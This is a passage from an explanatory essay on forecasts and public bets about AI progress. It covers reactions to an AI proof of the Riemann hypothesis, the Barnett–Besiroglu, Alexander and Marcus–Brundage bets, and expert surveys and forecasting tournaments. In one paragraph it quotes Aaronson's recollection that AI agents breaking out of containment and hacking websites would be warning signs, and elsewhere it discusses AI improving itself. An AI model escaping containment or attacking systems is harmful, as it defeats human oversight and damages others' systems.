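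Alpöge's account supports the claim about guidance. It also means the proof would not clearly have satisfied Litt's exception, which required an AI to work autonomously. But Marcus gives too little weight to the part of the account in which the human expert could not keep up at the end. The claim about guidance also does not extend to the rest of the year's results. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*'s report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

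Marcus also argues that the success may not carry far beyond mathematics, because other fields lack its tools for checking answers. A model can check its proofs in Lean, and Mathlib gives it more than two million lines of mathematics to build on. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. This is his best reason for caution. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods that rely on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, so he did not invent the argument to explain away the proof.

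Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, as brute force that didn't generalise to much else. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the Navier–Stokes work, had already called that result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison to AlphaGo's 37th move and thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them. Deep Blue is a poor match for Claude, a general language model that people also use for programming and ordinary writing, although the checking tools are as specialised as Marcus suggests.

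His account of his own record is selective. He mentions the 2024 prediction that came true, but not that in September 2024, as Häggström recalls, he accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might aim to solve the Riemann hypothesis. He also doesn't return to the "pure fantasy" of July 2025. Someone who read only the November post would think the date was all that had surprised him.

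### "The problem was easier than expected"

Another response was that a problem solved sooner than expected may have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, a long-time colleague of Yudkowsky's, accepted this but replied that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people thought, finding far more efficient AI algorithms might be too.

Soares is right that someone who misjudged the most closely studied problem in mathematics should be less sure of their judgement about other hard problems, including the ones they count on to hold AI back. This reply to the excuse removes one reason for confidence that better algorithms are out of reach, but doesn't establish that they are within reach.

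A short proof that everyone had overlooked would suggest that the problem was easy. The evidence so far suggests that it wasn't. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge expects others to simplify it enormously, and if they do, the excuse that the problem was easy will be more plausible.

Yudkowsky adds that when AI companies try thousands of problems and announce the successes, the solved problems will tend to be ones that happen to suit machines, however famous they are. A problem that people singled out beforehand avoids most of this selection bias, but not all of it, because P versus NP had a similar reputation and a proof there would have prompted the same remark. Solving one of two or three such problems is somewhat less striking than solving the only one.

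### A proof that nobody understands

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof has traditionally given people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a mathematician can go through the argument alone and see why the result is true, which requires a proof people can understand and share. Someone who accepts 17 million lines because they passed Lean's checks has to trust the software.

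The proof's length made this worse. Alpöge first said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Marcus repeated the figure. According to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge later admitted that the figure was a joke and that the true number was about 60,000.

Mathematicians had asked for understanding long before this, so asking for it now does not move the goalposts. Philosophers debated the same question after a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976. In the spring of 2026 Maynard said he would be "superexcited" by a proof from an alien, God or AI, provided he could understand it. By that standard the milestone is only half reached, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas for themselves.

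The complaint matters much less as evidence about AI, though. An argument that experts can't yet follow doesn't suggest a weaker machine than one they can follow. Readability affects how much mathematics gains from the proof and whether people can learn from it what the model can do. The Metaculus forecasts were about when someone would settle the hypothesis, and the Lean check shows that it has been settled.

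### What it implies for AI research

Yudkowsky infers that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. He compares the result to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, since the same production line might be able to reach weapons grade. Häggström notes that AI has advanced most in the past year in mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and he thinks all three have much in common with AI research. He therefore expects that AI may be able to start improving itself within months, and he calls the upheaval in his own profession "small potatoes" by comparison.

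Marcus and Yudkowsky both think that machines advance fastest where a computer can check the work, but they disagree about how much work that includes. AI research is harder to check than a mathematical proof written in Lean, because a new training method may need an expensive experiment and a gain in a small model may vanish in a large one. Still, measuring whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher on a test is far easier than telling whether a lawyer negotiated the best possible contract.

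The proof is therefore real but indirect evidence for Yudkowsky and Häggström's conclusion. Direct measurements of how well AI systems do AI research would be stronger evidence, and Häggström's "within months" depends far more on them than on a proof about prime numbers. Anyone who had followed the Navier–Stokes result and the October manuscripts should also have done much of their updating before 20 November, as with the olympiad gold.

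### "Wake me up when"

Two months before the proof, Aaronson (2026) described people who never make the update. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he recalls what he and other sceptical computer scientists used to say around 2006. They said that if AI were going to take over the world, there would be warning signs first. AI agents would break out of containment and hack websites, and machines would solve major mathematical problems, "even the Clay Millennium Problems". They would panic then, and someone should wake them up when it happened.

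By September 2026 Aaronson thought it had happened, and he complained of a "neverending shell game". He caricatures a person who says that of course AI can now solve Millennium Problems and that nobody ever denied it, despite having denied it themselves. This person asks to be woken when AI does the next thing, and when it does, they ask again. Aaronson says his own position is simply the sceptical one from 2006, updated on the news. He also writes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself was wrong.

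Aaronson's test is to imagine sending the past few weeks' news back twenty years and ask whether his younger self would have called it the start of a singularity, meaning runaway change driven by machines that improve themselves. He says yes, and allows "no backsies". This usefully holds people to a standard they set before they knew the outcome. But Aaronson is relying on memory, since he doesn't quote anything he wrote in 2006, and his younger self might have been wrong about what the sign would mean, as Hofstadter was about a machine chess champion.

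Litt's experience shows why the second weakness matters. He also had a standard, and when machines came close to meeting it, he found that they lacked many abilities he had expected to come with it. An honest sceptic can say the same about the Millennium Problems. Aaronson rightly objects to sceptics who say this without admitting their earlier claim, or while naming another test that will be just as easy to dismiss.

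### The jump in the P versus NP market

Some people revised their forecasts too far after the Riemann proof. P versus NP, which Aaronson now calls the "Final Boss" of mathematics, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within about a week of the proof, the price of a bet that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in a real-money prediction market.

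A rise from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. Mowshowitz calls it an overreaction, but also thinks the market should have been above 5% beforehand. He hadn't known the market existed, so few people may have bothered to correct the old price. If a fair price had been 15%, a rise to 50% would still have multiplied the odds by about 6. That is a large update to make from a proof in another field, even one that showed how badly forecasters had misjudged the pace of AI mathematics.

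The prices for different dates also fit together badly. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days, by the end of 2026. At a steady rate, a 50% chance by the end of 2027 would imply only about 6% for those 37 days. Traders may have suspected that a company already had a proof and was waiting to announce it, which would justify a higher price for 2026. Alpöge's own timeline had ended on 16 November, four days before he told the public. Mowshowitz thought 16% was too high and the prices for 2029 and later were too low.

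## Public bets on lists of tasks

The result on a single task can mislead both sides of an argument about AI. Someone may find a method that does that task and little else, or progress on it may stall because no company has a reason to try, as with the Atari game in Metaculus's question. Several people have therefore bet on lists of tasks, with a rule for how many a machine must do.

### Barnett and Besiroglu bet against short timelines

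In April 2022, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, put the chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later bet against Caplan and Litt that progress would be rapid, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by January 2026, at even odds, or by January 2030, at three to one in their favour. The table lists the seven events and what Barnett wrote about each in a later retrospective.

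| Event | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | The trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years |
| A company trains one model with over 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | This would happen if computing kept doubling every six months |
| AI scores over 90% on the MATH test without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
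| AI solves over 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass its checks |
| AI wins gold at the mathematics olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at near-human speed | He still thought this one was hard |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

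Two readers accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one.

Other readers complained that the offer didn't contradict the post it answered. The 2030 bet made sense only for someone at least 75% sure that two of the events would happen, so a person who believed the post's 30% figure could consistently turn it down. Barnett replied that all seven tasks would be trivial for a machine with general intelligence and very easy for one a few steps short of it. The post's author answered that a program could become dangerous by writing software long before anyone had built good driverless cars or dishwashing robots.

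The terms were also riskier for Barnett and Besiroglu than they look. If each of the seven events had an independent 25% chance, two or more would happen about 56% of the time. When Barnett took the 2030 bet, he said he expected to lose it but that the odds still made it worth taking.

A few months later, a Google model raised the best score on MATH from 6.9% to about 50%. Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He had just downloaded the test for the first time and found many simple problems in it, and he noticed that the old record came from a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model. He concluded that he had mainly overrated the test's difficulty rather than underrated language models' mathematical ability, and he brought his median date for general intelligence forward by only a few years.

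One of Barnett's opponents replied that if existing models could have done this all along, Barnett had been underrating them, and that this was a reason to expect faster progress. The opponent offered to replace MATH with a harder benchmark at the same odds. Barnett declined, saying he had been careless the first time and knew of no better test.

By December he had also moved his median date for AI that transforms the economy from about 2070 to 2047. In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) he wrote that ChatGPT had convinced him that language models could learn to reason over many steps, and he stressed that he had been wrong because of his "prior state of ignorance" about what models could do. He had also underestimated how much companies would spend, and a forecasting model he had built gave earlier dates than his intuition. On the Manifold page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer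 AI timelines*, he later attributed the likely loss to timelines that "were simply too long" and to his failure to extrapolate past trends.

The remark about MATH was fair, because he had looked at the problems, but the retrospective found similar mistakes in six of the seven conditions, each of which had made the event look further off than it was. Unrelated mistakes would have made some events look too distant and others too close. Six in the same direction suggest that his sense of the pace of progress was wrong, and he could not have learned this from a bet on MATH alone.

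Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, nearly three years before the first deadline, although it was not clear that AI had met any of the conditions. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for example, but the bet required at least 80% on each of its 57 subjects. He thought that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded that December, and both men paid. A reader who rechecked the list about three years after the offer found that AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics conditions, but not yet the ones involving the dishes and the Tesla.

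Barnett kept one reservation, which he had already stated when he made the bet: good benchmark scores are a long way from a transformed economy. The list was therefore a better test of his opponents' view than of his own, since a machine could do most of the tasks without changing the economy much.

### Five pictures in three years

Scott Alexander's bet grew out of his attempt in June 2022 to design a stained-glass window with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The program drew the right objects but combined them wrongly, such as by putting a fox's lipstick on an astronaut. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of this within months. A reader called Vitor replied that such failures were "the very heart of the issue", because they showed the program had no internal model of the world. Vitor thought the problem might be "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building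 general intelligence.

They bet $100, though one account by the data-labelling company Surge AI puts the stake at $3,000. Alexander would win if, on 1 June 2025, the best image generator could draw three of these five scenes:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, whose shoulder supports a raven with a key in its mouth;
- a man in a factory, in oils, looking at a cat in a top hat;
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail;
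- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick;
- a farmer in a cathedral, in pixel art, with a red basketball.

The generator had ten tries at each scene, and at least one picture had to be right in every detail. If the two men disagreed, the essayist Gwern would decide. Allowing ten tries made the test much easier. A generator that drew each scene correctly only one time in five would produce at least one correct picture of a given scene 89% of the time, and its backer would win the bet about 99% of the time.

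Alexander declared victory that September in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct, and accepted one robot as a farmer because it had a little hat. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI asked his professional labellers to check the images. They accepted only the cat, objecting that the bell looked more like a globe, the robot was hardly a farmer, and the basketball was orange. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait for the deadline.

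Here an optimist had read the criteria loosely in his own favour, though sceptics are usually the ones accused of changing the test. Many forecasters were also too generous. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) lists a 90% forecast that a model would satisfy Chen that year. In January 2024 Chen's team judged that DALL-E 3 had succeeded on two of the five scenes, and the question resolved as "no". Surge AI still expected Alexander to win by 2025, but asked how well the bet measured understanding of images.

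In late 2024 Alexander credited Google's Imagen 3 with getting three scenes right, while a LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, credited it with four. Chen was no longer answering messages, so Alexander let the bet run to its deadline. On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt. Gwern ruled that Alexander had clearly won, and counted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander admitted that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right "by coincidence".

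He also concluded that people call pattern-matching "real understanding" once the patterns are as deep as those that humans can match. He admitted that GPT-4o still failed when he asked for an image of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but said he couldn't prove it.

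The next day, Gary Marcus replied in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the skill of building a scene from its parts. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they might have entered the training data. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a new scene that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed all four times.

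Marcus had already made this objection in June 2022, when he told Alexander that the particular prompts mattered less than the general kind of failure. His new examples are good evidence against mastery. But contamination can't explain the whole improvement, because Marcus found GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2 and reported that it correctly drew a new scene of his, a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball.

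He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and offered Alexander a new bet. For years he had used a horse riding an astronaut as an example of what image generators could not draw. That example has since become weak. Willison (2026) shows a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle.

Vitor's remark about general intelligence has held up less well than Marcus's objection. If drawing these scenes required general intelligence, GPT-4o would have to be generally intelligent, and neither Alexander nor Marcus thought it was.

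### Marcus's offer to Musk

Marcus had made his own list in the spring of 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029. *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* proposed a $100,000 bet on five tasks that Marcus thought AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI did at least three. Others offered to add money, and *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) repeated the challenge for $500,000. Musk did not accept the bet.

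The list therefore has no opponent or arbiter. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three tasks. This was a reasonable reading of the word "general", but an opponent would have had to agree to the change.

### The bet with Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks in their bet. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both men promised to donate their own sum whatever happens, so only the choice of charity is at stake. If the money were at stake too, Brundage would have needed a 91% chance of winning to break even. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave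 him a 17% chance.

A panel that both men accept will judge the tasks, with wide discretion. It should count a task as done if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if no company has tried. This avoids the problem with the Atari game. The panel can allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten separate systems.

Unusually, the two men also agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, though they did not say how they would interpret seven.

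No panel has ruled on anything yet, so the last column of the table is a provisional reading of published tests and forecasts.

| Task | Musk list | Brundage list | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain it | Yes | Yes | Probably met, but disputed |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Yes | Yes | Probably met, but disputed |
| Write short biographies without inventing facts | No | Yes | Open |
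| Learn a new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Write a Pulitzer-level book, both fiction and non-fiction | No | Yes | Open |
| Write an Oscar-level screenplay | No | Yes | Open |
| Make a Nobel-level discovery with little human help | No | Yes | Disputed |
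| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Yes | Yes | Close, but open |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | Yes | No | Open |

Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* gave a 99% chance of success before 2030, and the same chance for the film task. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of many people's forecasts, says AI had perhaps passed the reading task by the end of 2025. Marcus (2025) predicted in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks that year, and the review rated this forecast correct.

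The best evidence on video games comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle worlds that a program must explore without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Commercial games are much larger, but the skill tested is close to the one Marcus described.

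For code, Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines without seeing the original code. That meets the length Marcus required, but the model was reproducing an existing program, and a program can pass every test and still contain bugs. The person running Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* dropped the requirement that the code have no bugs at all, because it can't be tested. That market stood at 80%, but for an easier task than the one Marcus set.

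The proof task now has several pass marks. Marcus's original wording was "arbitrary proofs". After Daniel Litt raised concerns, the task's original author, Ernest Davis, agreed to a test in which AI must convert all of 20 papers that rely on results in or close to the existing formal libraries. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* requires AI to convert three quarters of the new proofs from a year, and traders gave that a 70% chance. AI has already written the Riemann proof in Lean, and AGI Society reports that Astra formalised OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Both proofs involve harder mathematics than most published papers, but formalising them doesn't show that a system can convert 20 papers out of 20.

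The Navier–Stokes result is also the best candidate for the discovery task, since the Riemann proof needed Alpöge's guidance. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the panel would first have to decide whether mathematics counts as science. The legal-brief task depends on whether a system can avoid errors such as invented citations, while the many invented citations in court filings show that lawyers and litigants use AI carelessly. The kitchen task is the only one on either list that needs a body, and Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, shows a forecast of just 27%.

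### The argument over what the lists measure

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to Astra. Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definition, and pointed to the ten tasks. According to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, Marcus credited Astra with only one or two of them. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, arguing that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's.

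Marcus had published the list almost two years before that September, and an opponent had signed it, so he was not changing his criteria. But the complaint about difficulty is right. Three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, which almost no human could produce, and Brundage needs AI to do at least one of them even if it does the other seven. According to the bet's terms, some of the criteria came from an essay about matching leading humans, so a machine's failure to meet them is weak evidence that it lacks ordinary general intelligence.

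The older list is a better test of that. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of its five tasks before 2030. If a single system does so, Marcus would have lost to Musk. Citing only the ten tasks against a claim like Huang's leaves out the easier standard that Marcus proposed in 2022.

In an online discussion in July 2026, people praised Marcus for making concrete claims but said the claims had been wrong. He asked which ones, and said his main claim from 2022, that more training data alone would not cure invented facts and poor reasoning, still seemed true. A commenter agreed that nobody had yet won the ten-task bet, but cited reasoning problems that Marcus had once used to show GPT-2's limits, all of which current models solve.

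Companies have added many other methods since 2022, so the claim about data alone may well be true but is little help in predicting what AI will be able to do. The two lists apply whatever method a company uses, and critics can hold Marcus to them. He therefore deserves the praise even for tasks he turns out to have misjudged.

### Why winning changes so few minds

A longer list protects both sides from a single odd result, but less than its length suggests, because the same general models do most of the tasks and the successes tend to come together. In Barnett and Besiroglu's list, AI systems did the on-screen tasks within a few years but not the two physical ones, so the seven outcomes look more like two results.

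The cut-off causes a different problem. Suppose that at the end of 2027 the panel agrees that AI has completed seven of Marcus and Brundage's tasks but splits over a screenplay. The result would then depend on the judges' taste in films. Their verdict should hardly affect an observer's beliefs, because seven successes and a good screenplay are nearly the same evidence as eight successes. Yet people would argue mostly about the screenplay, and whoever lost by one task could dismiss the other seven as irrelevant.

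A clear result on one task does not guarantee that people will update their views either. In 2023 a LessWrong user bet $500 against Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to arbitrate. The user thought that once machines could beat people at mathematics, people would have no fundamental advantage left. If they lost the bet, they promised to conclude that AI lacked good search methods more than computing power. They also asked doubters to state their views beforehand because otherwise, they wrote, people stay in a "superposition state" in which no outcome would surprise them.

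After OpenAI announced its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the winner of the bet asked how to use the win to get people to revise their views. Some readers had no reason to revise theirs. One had written beforehand that AI would probably master mathematics soon, because proof checkers let it practise alone, and that this would say little about its other abilities. Most onlookers had not written down a prediction, and the $500 bet gave them no reason to say what they had expected.

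## Surveys and tournaments: how groups of forecasters scored and whether they changed

Many of the forecasts discussed so far are remembered because they were badly wrong or unusually accurate. Surveys and tournaments give a fairer picture because they ask many people about many milestones and record the answers before anyone knows the outcomes.

### The 2016 expert survey

In spring 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of the 352 who replied. The survey listed 32 tasks, from folding laundry and winning at the video game Angry Birds to writing a bestseller and proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced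 laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. They expected 20 of the 32 to be feasible within ten years.

Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the forecasts in February 2023. The experts' answers implied that machines would have done about nine of the tasks by then, and he counted ten. He gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29).

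Levermore also shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, which gave a score of 0.31, and he took this as a sign that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But giving every task the same 28% chance, or nine in 32, would have scored about 0.22. The experts estimated well how many tasks would be achieved but had little idea which ones. Levermore rounded their probabilities down, however, which may have made their score slightly worse.

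Alexander reached a similar verdict in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six tasks that machines had done earlier than the median forecast and six that they had done later, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". The dates in his table suggest that seven or eight were late, which is still a fairly even split.

The date of the scoring matters more, because in 2023 a task with a median forecast of 2026 could count as early but not yet as late. All six early successes had that median, and so did nine tasks that machines had not yet done, including assembling any Lego set and writing a top-forty song. Any of the nine still undone when 2026 ends will be late.

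The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Respondents asked when there would be an even chance of a machine writing a top-forty song gave a median of ten years, while those asked for the chance of this within ten years said 27.5%. Both scorers used the first kind of answer, which gave the earlier date in five of the ten tasks that Levermore checked and the later date in two. If scored on the second kind, the experts would probably look too pessimistic about progress. The same problem affected the survey's largest question. Respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 45 years, but to be able to take over every occupation only in 122 years.

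### Which tasks had machines done?

Levermore first counted the milestone for the strategy game StarCraft II as reached because a program had beaten professionals more than half the time. He changed his mind after deciding that "the best human players" meant the very best. One of them, Serral, had lost to the program mainly while playing under heavy restrictions.

He was more generous about a task that required a machine to explain its moves in any computer game that machines play well. He played Scrabble with ChatGPT, asked it to imagine watching another program play *Montezuma's Revenge*, and then changed his verdict to say the task had been done. These two changes raised the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21.

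Another task required a system to write a sorting program in Python, given only a specification and some examples. OpenAI's Codex could do it, but had seen such programs in its training data. Levermore decided that the limit applied only to what the system receives when it does the task, not to its training data. He first rejected the high-school history essay because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's essays 9 out of 20 or less, then accepted it after a reader pointed to better ones from Microsoft's Bing. Alexander counted the essay as done in 2023, the year the experts had named. Alexander marks speech transcription as done in one of his two tables and not done in the other.

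Some forecasts can't be scored. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and would be able to do 40% within five years. Those five years have passed, but nobody had listed the tasks or said how to count them.

### The 2022 and 2023 rounds

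Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the experts did badly. Alexander found nine tasks that machines had done earlier than the new median forecasts, and none that were late or on time. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so soon.

Some of those successes came before the survey. A program had beaten a champion of the World Series of Poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents thought machines would reach that level in 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. That assumption can't explain their answers on five tasks that they expected to take four to ten years, which ChatGPT managed about three months after the survey closed.

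Alexander suspects that respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable for a problem of a given difficulty, whatever the year. If so, the typical forecast date should have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas it would have stayed the same if the group had held to its forecasts. The date for the median task moved three years later. A wait of five to ten years for a moderately hard task happened to be about right in 2016 but was far too long by 2022, so the earlier success looks partly lucky.

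*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey, which came after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table gives the year by which respondents in each round put the chance at 50%.

| Survey | Machines better at every task | Machines able to take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
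| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task had moved by only one year over six years, then moved by thirteen years in the next one. Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Many of these tasks were only five to ten years away, so their dates couldn't have moved thirteen years earlier, but respondents still changed their forecast for the full set of tasks far more than their forecasts for individual ones.

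They remained much too cautious about mathematics. In late 2023 they gave machines an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution about three years later.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

Exam-style benchmarks prevent most arguments about whether a milestone was reached, because the result is a number. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores on four such benchmarks. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The table shows their forecasts for the end of June 2022.

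| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the range that forecasters had considered 90% likely. They had not expected the record on MATH to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that even this forecast seemed "wild" to him. The MATH result came from the Google model that led Barnett to lower his estimate of his chances of winning his bet. Google published it on the day of the forecast's deadline, and the forecast would have looked much better if the result had come out a day later.

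Steinhardt concluded that the progress was surprising, even after considering several excuses for the forecasters. The average payout was about $20 a question, the website limited how much uncertainty they could express, and they may not have been very skilled. But he had separately paid about $2,500 to a respected forecasting group that faced no such limit, and the 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026. He also thought most machine-learning researchers, himself included, would have done worse than the people he paid.

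Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had corrected his earlier caution without overshooting. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better.

The Hypermind forecasters corrected only one of their two mistakes. Their new range for MATH included the result, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low. Steinhardt had warned them publicly that their median of 72.5% was less than one could get by combining two existing models. They also made their final forecasts a month after he made his, so a lack of information doesn't explain the error.

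Steinhardt had written down his reasons as well as his numbers, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. He had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH but forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Two results are too few to show that he forecasts well, but his written reasons tell us much more about his forecasting than the percentages alone would.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

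From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in one of these fields. Others were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

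| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figure for the olympiad is close to Christiano's 8%. Based on the olympiad result alone, an observer who had trusted the two groups equally about AI should now trust the experts 3.7 times as much. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives a factor of about 65, but that is far too high, because the same advance in language models caused all four surprises. Both groups' forecasts were too low on every question, though the experts' were closer.

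Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. This is partly because the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by nearly twice as much as the superforecasters. The superforecasters' doubts about new technology may be a sound habit in general, even though they made their AI forecasts less accurate.

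Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so this result is a poor guide to forecasting AI benchmarks, where assuming no change would have been very inaccurate.

The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Neither people who fear AI nor people who don't can therefore cite this tournament as evidence that they forecast better, despite the superforecasters' reputation. The evidence is also limited, because few of the questions were about AI and accuracy on hydrogen prices may be a poor guide to someone's judgement of AI. More questions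 will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

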